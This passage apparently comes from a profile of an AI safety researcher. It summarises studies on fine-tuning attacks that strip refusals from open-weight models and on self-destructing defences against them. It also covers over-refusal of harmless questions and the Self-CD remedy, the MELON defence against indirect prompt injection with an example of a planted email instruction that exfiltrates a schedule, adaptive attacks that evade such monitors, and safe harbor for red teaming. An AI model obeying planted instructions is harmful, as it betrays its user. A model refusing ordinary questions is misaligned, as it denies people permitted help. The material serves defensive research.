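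Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Steps Further*, tested the simplest way around these defences, which is to keep training. They tried six defences on each of four models and ran the same attack at three intensities. All 72 runs ended with a more harmful model than the developer would have released. In the most intense runs on Llama 3.1, the defended models nearly matched the undefended one in harmfulness. One defence did keep harmfulness low on one model at all three intensities. But a defender has to choose a method before release, after which an attacker can train for as long as necessary.

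These defences may still be worth having against weaker threats. When Hossain and colleagues tuned a defence called Booster against a short attack in which only 2% of the data was harmful, it cut Qwen3-8B's harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07, though it did little against the full-strength attack. That protection could help when fine-tuning is careless or when customers use a supervised service.

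The idea of a model that breaks under harmful retraining was already in print when Yang's team suggested it. Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Destructing Models*, had tried to make a language model hard to adapt for extracting demographic information about people. The more recent method by Wang, Zhu and Wang, called SEAM, aims to make the whole model fail. Its central term is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{sd}}(\theta)=\frac{g_a\cdot g_b}{\lVert g_a\rVert\,\lVert g_b\rVert}$$

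Training follows gradients, which show how to change the weights to reduce errors. Here, $g_a$ is the gradient for harmful examples and $g_b$ is the gradient for ordinary ones. The fraction is 1 when they point the same way and −1 when they point in opposite directions. SEAM pushes it towards −1, so that each step that improves harmful answers makes ordinary answers worse. Another term makes harmful answers harder to learn, so an attacker has to take more of these damaging steps.

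On Llama 2, SEAM lowered average ability only slightly, from 51.6 to 50.8. After weak attacks, the model still refused harmful requests. Strong attacks brought its average ability below 30, close to guessing on some tests, and made its answers uninformative. The defence also worked when Wang and colleagues mixed harmful examples into ordinary training data. The inventors ran these tests themselves, on fairly small models, so it is unclear how SEAM would do on very large ones or against attacks designed to preserve ability.

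Related methods have done poorly in other researchers' tests. Two of the six defences that Zloczower and colleagues tested, CTRAP and SDD, were meant to self-destruct. Such a defence succeeds if the model becomes useless as it becomes harmful. Harmfulness rose in every run with either defence, but that alone doesn't prove they failed, because ability also fell in several of the 72 runs. TamperBench gives clearer evidence because it counts only models that keep their ability. In its tests, SDD left average harmfulness within 0.04 of the undefended level on two models.

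### What developers do about it in 2026

No remedy yet makes refusal permanent in a model that anyone can retrain. Casper and colleagues note that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. Before releasing a model, a developer can still remove the refusals itself and test what the model could do without them. As of March 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had published such a test. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) found no common standard for deciding when to release an advanced model's weights.

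Thinking Machines has since described a similar test of its open-weight models, Inkling and Inkling-Small, in *A Safe Path to Open Weights*. The company says refusal isn't a durable safeguard because users can remove it. It fine-tuned versions of both models to comply with harmful requests and tested them on tasks related to weapons and cyberattacks. These versions were no more capable than open models already available, so the company judged that releasing Inkling and Inkling-Small would add little risk. This is a sensible response to the problem "Shadow Alignment" raised, since it assumes users will remove the refusals. But the test compares each model with those already released, so the accepted level of danger can rise as more capable models come out. Thinking Machines says its approach will have to change as its models get closer to the frontier.

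Reflection AI also treats the question as unsolved. One of its job advertisements for safety staff lists resistance to fine-tuning attacks among the most important research problems for open weights. The job also includes building classifiers to catch harmful requests and answers, and testing each model against risk thresholds before release. The work Yang lists at the company is in other areas.

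## What defences, rules and checks has he helped to propose?

Yang has also co-written proposals for making models safer or easier to check, though other researchers led the main ones. The first of these came out in January 2024, less than four months after "Shadow Alignment", and is about the opposite fault, over-refusal.

### Refusals of harmless questions

A safety-trained model may refuse to explain how to kill a Python process, which just means stopping a program, because the question contains the word "kill". Chenyu Shi and Xiao Wang of Fudan University led a 2024 study, *Navigating the OverKill in Large Language Models*, that looked for the cause of such refusals and for a remedy that needs no retraining. Yang is fifth of its ten authors.

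The team took ordinary questions that seven models had always answered and added alarming words without changing what the questions asked. In one version, they replaced a word such as "believe" with the label "unethical" and told the model what the label stood for. On two sets of general questions altered this way, the three Llama 2 models refused at least 95%, while GPT-4 refused 10% and 14%. Some of that gap may come from the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer puts ahead of the user's question, because Llama 2's stressed safety and GPT-4's did not. Shi and colleagues write that all seven models refused more than 60% of the altered questions, but that is true only of the averages across models.

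To find the cause, they asked two models to classify questions as safe or unsafe and measured how much a given word affected the answer:

$$I=\left|\sum_h A_h\odot\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial A_h}\right|$$

$A_h$ is the weight that attention head $h$, one component of the model, gives to the word. The derivative is how much the prediction error $\mathcal{L}$ would change if that weight changed. "Kill" had about as much influence in "How can I kill a Python process?" as in "How can I kill a person?" A system prompt that stressed safety increased the influence of such words.

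The remedy, Self-CD (self-contrastive decoding), runs the model twice for each new word, once with the safety prompt and once without. Let $y$ be the model's scores for the possible next words with the prompt, and $y'$ the scores without it. Then

$$\Delta=y-y',\qquad P_{\text{new}}=\operatorname{softmax}(y-\alpha\Delta)$$

where softmax turns scores into probabilities and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the correction. Suppose "Sorry" and "Sure" score 3 and 1 with the safety prompt, and 2 and 2 without it. $\Delta$ is then 1 and −1. At the recommended $\alpha$ of 2.5, the new scores are 0.5 and 3.5, and the chance of "Sorry" over "Sure" falls from 88% to 5%. Setting $\alpha$ to 1 would simply give back $y'$, so the recommended value pushes the model further from refusal than deleting the safety prompt does.

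The average refusal rate across eight open-weight models fell from 37% to 5% on the safe questions in XSTest, a public test set. The team also made its own set, OKTest, for which GPT-4 generated 300 harmless questions with alarming words and the team checked them by hand. Refusals there fell from about 29% to 7%. (The paper's text and table give different starting averages for both sets.) Leaving out the safety prompt, with no new method, lowered the rates to about 21% and 15%, which is half or more of the improvement.

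Shi and colleagues compared answers to dangerous questions before and after applying Self-CD and found almost no loss of safety. Qi, Lyu and colleagues (2026) did find a loss in *Please refuse to answer me!*, which tested Self-CD on small versions of three newer models, Llama 3, Gemma 2 and Qwen3. Self-CD still reduced false refusals on all three, from 33% to 20% on Llama 3. But refusals of harmful requests also fell, from 99% to 92% on Llama 3 and by five or six percentage points on the other two.

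Self-CD pushes the model away from refusing even when a request is harmful. Qi, Lyu and colleagues propose a rival method that decides at each word whether to push the model towards or away from refusing. It cut Llama 3's false refusals to 17%, and the model still refused 99% of harmful requests.

### Agents that follow a stranger's instructions

Indirect prompt injection hides instructions in material an agent reads, such as a web page or a message, to divert it from its user's task. The attacker needs no access to the agent itself, and the instructions can make it send an email or transfer money, as well as write bad text. Filtering for harmful content doesn't solve this, because the hidden task may be an ordinary one, such as forwarding a file, that is wrong only because the user didn't ask for it.

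Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *MELON*, therefore test whether the agent's next action depends on the user's request. Kaijie Zhu of UCSB led the work, and Yang is second of five authors. When an attack succeeds, they reason,

$$P(A_{t+1}\mid T_u,A_{1:t},O_{1:t})\approx P(A_{t+1}\mid O_{1:t})$$

$T_u$ is the user's task, $A_{1:t}$ are the agent's actions so far, and $O_{1:t}$ is what its tools have returned. The next action, $A_{t+1}$, would be about as likely if the user had asked for something else.

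Suppose a user asks an email assistant to summarise today's messages and say when the user's next meeting is. One message contains an instruction to send the week's schedule to an outside address. After the assistant has read the messages, MELON runs the same model again. This masked run includes the messages but replaces the user's request with a neutral instruction to summarise the content and carry out any instructions in it.

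If the planted line works, both runs try to email the outside address. The masked run doesn't include the user's request, so the request can't be the reason for the email, and MELON stops the assistant before the email goes out. If the planted line fails, the assistant opens the calendar while the masked run tries to send the email. The actions don't match, so the assistant carries on. If the messages contain no planted line, the masked run should just write a summary.

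The same action may appear in different words or at different times in the two runs. MELON turns each tool call into a short description, compares the descriptions by meaning, and raises an alarm if their similarity passes 0.8. For emails, it compares only the recipients. It also keeps every call from the masked runs, because a diverted assistant may finish part of the user's task first. It ignores the text that accompanies the calls. When the team compared that text as well, attack success in one test rose from 1% to 17%.

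The team used AgentDojo, a set of simulated banking, travel, Slack and office tasks, with 629 attack cases and four styles of attack. MELON-Aug is a version of MELON that also repeats the user's request to the agent. All figures are percentages, and the two "under attack" columns are averages over the four styles.

| Model | Defence | Successful attacks | Tasks completed under attack | Tasks completed with no attack |
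|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | None | 16.1 | 69.1 | 80.4 |
| GPT-4o | MELON | 0.2 | 58.8 | 68.0 |
| GPT-4o | MELON-Aug | 0.3 | 68.7 | 76.3 |
| o3-mini | None | 15.8 | 46.5 | 57.7 |
| o3-mini | MELON | 1.0 | 36.3 | 50.5 |
| o3-mini | MELON-Aug | 0.6 | 37.3 | 55.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | None | 28.5 | 54.7 | 74.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | MELON | 1.3 | 46.3 | 63.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | MELON-Aug | 0.7 | 52.9 | 67.0 |

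MELON reduces task completion more when attacks are strong. The most effective attack style succeeded 51% of the time on undefended GPT-4o and 1% with MELON, but the share of tasks completed fell from 54% to 33%. Some of this loss is unavoidable because MELON ends the whole run when it detects an attack. The second run also roughly doubles the cost of calling the model.

On GPT-4o, MELON raised false alarms in nine of the attack-free tasks (9.3%). In all nine, the user had asked the agent to follow instructions stored elsewhere, such as a to-do list on a website. Zhu and colleagues argue that these requests are real security risks. They may be right, but people will want agents to work through to-do lists, and MELON can't distinguish a trusted list from a planted one.

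The team also examined 66 attacks that got past the defence. In 73% of them, the attack worked through what the agent wrote to the user, for instance by recommending an expensive purchase. MELON checks only tool calls, so it can't catch these.

The published title calls the defence "provable". The proof applies to an extended version that repeats the masked run with $n$ different neutral instructions and averages the similarity scores. The chance of a false alarm is then at most

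$$\exp\left(-2n(\theta-\mu_B)^2\right)$$

where $\theta$ is the alarm threshold and $\mu_B$ is the average score when nothing is wrong. A matching formula covers missed attacks. With 100 instructions, a threshold of 0.5 and an average of 0.3, the limit is about 0.03%. (The paper gives 0.018%, which doesn't follow from its formula.) But the proof needs the runs to make their mistakes independently, and runs of one model on the same text probably share many of them. A hundred extra runs per step would also be very expensive.

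Later evaluations by other teams are mixed. *AttriGuard* (2026), which introduces a competing defence, reports that MELON cut the success rate of attacks on Gemini 2.5 Flash from 16.9% to 0.3%. On Llama 3.3 70B, the rate fell only from 15.5% to 10.5%, a much smaller drop than Zhu and colleagues had found on the same model with a different mix of attacks. In *The Devil is in the Context* (2026), attacks on a set of newly generated cases succeeded about as often with MELON as with no defence.

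Fixed tests also make defences in general look stronger than they are, because a real attacker can adapt to a defence. *AutoDojo* (2026) describes an automated attack that does this. On one GPT-4o-mini agent, five defences had nearly stopped the standard attacks, but the adaptive attack succeeded more often against four of them. *ROPE* (2026) applied this kind of attack to MELON, and some attempts succeeded.

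Yang is also second author of *TrustAgent* (2024), led by Wenyue Hua. *TrustAgent* gives an agent a written "constitution" of safety rules and applies them before, during and after the agent plans its actions.

### Protecting outsiders who test models

Researchers can find such weaknesses only if they are free to attack the systems. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) argue that AI companies' terms of use discourage these attacks, known as red teaming. Yang is thirteenth of the 23 authors, so the position is the group's. The argument bears on his own research, because the paper cites "Shadow Alignment" as an example of useful outside work. He has also co-written papers on jailbreaking, which means getting a model to ignore its safety training.

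The terms of the popular services forbid bypassing safeguards, whatever the motive. A company can close a researcher's account without giving a reason, or sue the researcher. The group knew that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research. Midjourney repeatedly suspended the artist Reid Southen, one of the 23 authors, after he reported that its image generator had a "visual plagiarism problem".

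Longpre and colleagues say that fear of such treatment leads researchers to choose milder topics, delay publication or share findings only with people they know. Their evidence is informal. It comes from conversations among themselves and their colleagues, and they acknowledge that it leaves out people who never started this kind of research. If the rules frightened many of those people off, the conversations understate the problem.

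Some companies already offered researchers special access, but the group says contacts at the company seemed to help applicants. Several also promised not to pursue people who reported security flaws. Those promises mostly covered traditional problems such as account break-ins, and Meta and Anthropic kept the sole right to decide who was acting in good faith.

The group asks companies for two voluntary commitments. The first is a legal safe harbor, a promise not to sue good-faith researchers under US computer-misuse or copyright law. Researchers would have to report flaws promptly, avoid other people's data and keep sensitive details private for an agreed period, usually 90 days. The company could not be the only judge of good faith.

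The second is a technical safe harbor, which protects researchers' accounts. Companies can't easily tell researchers from malicious users, so the group suggests two ways to distinguish them. Universities or other trusted bodies could approve researchers in advance and take responsibility for any misuse, or companies could let users appeal and give reasons for their decisions, ideally with independent review.

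One worry is that malicious users would claim to be researchers. The group replies that protection depends on conduct, which a court or reviewer can examine afterwards, so anyone who breaks the rules loses it. This works better for lawsuits than for decisions about cutting off accounts, which a company has to make while the suspicious activity is going on. Approving researchers in advance avoids this problem, but the group concedes that companies might choose only a few partners. A company's promise also can't protect anyone from criminal charges, and producing some kinds of content is a crime even in a test. The group wants governments to address this by issuing guidance or changing the law.

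Before the paper was published, OpenAI read a draft and extended its safe harbor to "academic model safety research", though the group found the scope unclear. Even so, none of the seven developers examined offered comprehensive protection, according to Stanford HAI. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) then made the case to US policymakers in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*.

In January 2026, HackerOne (2026), a company that connects organisations with security researchers, published a standard legal safe harbor for AI testing. It meets much of the group's first request, but only where a company adopts it. In March, OpenAI (2026) opened a public programme for reports of abuse and safety risks that don't count as security flaws. The programme is open to some of the research that older schemes left out, though OpenAI still sets the terms.

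Government protection is less clear. The US Justice Department said in 2022 that prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research. HackerOne has pressed the department to explain how this applies to AI, according to CyberScoop. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to describe their adversarial testing, but that testing can be internal, so the Act doesn't guarantee outsiders access.

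Yang has a small part in a related effort by MLCommons, an industry and academic consortium, to develop a shared AI safety test. He is one of about a hundred authors of *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (Vidgen, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024), which presents an early version of the test. He is also an author of its successor, *AILuminate* (2025). *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025) describes how AILuminate set out to fix problems in the first version that could have given people a false sense of safety.

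### Checking a model's reasoning from the inside

At Meta, Yang worked on checking models' reasoning. Models often solve a problem by writing out steps, called a chain of thought, and some of the steps are wrong. In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2025) asked whether a wrong step leaves a trace in the computation behind it. Zheng Zhao led the work as an intern at FAIR, and Yang is third of five authors. The paper is the ICLR oral that Yang lists on his CV.

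The team modified Llama 3.1 8B so that they could follow its computation. In each layer, they replaced a block of calculations with a transcoder, which is trained to give nearly the same output using only a few active "features". A feature often corresponds to something a person can name, such as multiplication. For each reasoning step, they worked backwards from the output to find which features and input words had influenced it. This produced an attribution graph, a map with features and words as points and their influence on each other as links.

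They kept the parts of the map that carried about 80% of the influence and reduced them to a list of numbers, such as how many features were active, how strongly, and how densely they were connected. They then trained a classifier to predict from these numbers whether a step was wrong. The labelled steps came from true-or-false logic expressions, arithmetic expressions and GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. A program checked the steps in the first two. For GSM8K, a larger Llama model labelled the steps, and the team reviewed many of the labels by hand.

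The table gives AUROC scores (50 is guessing). The baselines use the model's output probabilities or simpler readings of its internal state.

| Test task | Best baseline | Trained on the same task | Trained on one other task (better of two) | Trained on all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 58.8 | 75.9 | 61.6 | 65.2 |
| Arithmetic | 76.5 | 92.5 | 69.6 | 90.5 |
| Word problems | 62.6 | 70.2 | 57.0 | 70.6 |

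The method beat every baseline when trained and tested on the same kind of task, but it transferred poorly to other kinds. A classifier trained on arithmetic did worse than the best baseline on word problems, which also involve arithmetic. Training on all three tasks recovered most of the loss, so one classifier can learn several kinds of error, but it apparently needs examples of each.

Even at its best, the classifier is not yet accurate enough to be a usable checker. If it caught 95% of the wrong steps, it would also flag 80% of the correct ones in word problems and 37% in arithmetic. Zhao and colleagues say the method takes too much computation to be a practical verifier, and they present it as a tool for studying why reasoning fails.

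In one example, the model was working out 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7). It correctly added 5 and 9, but then multiplied the 14 by 7 too early. The classifier flagged the step, and the team traced the error to an unusually active feature associated with multiplication. When they switched that feature off and ran the step again, the model added 7 to get 21 and went on to the right answer, 147. They corrected another error by strengthening a feature that had been too weak. These corrections are better evidence than a correlation would be that the features helped cause the mistakes, but they come from only two hand-picked cases.

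A more recent paper from his time at Meta, *Beyond Reasoning Gains* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026), is also about reasoning. Reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check has made models much better at mathematics, but it can also make them lose general abilities they had before. The paper proposes a way to limit that loss. Hoang Phan led the work, and Yang is second of nine authors.
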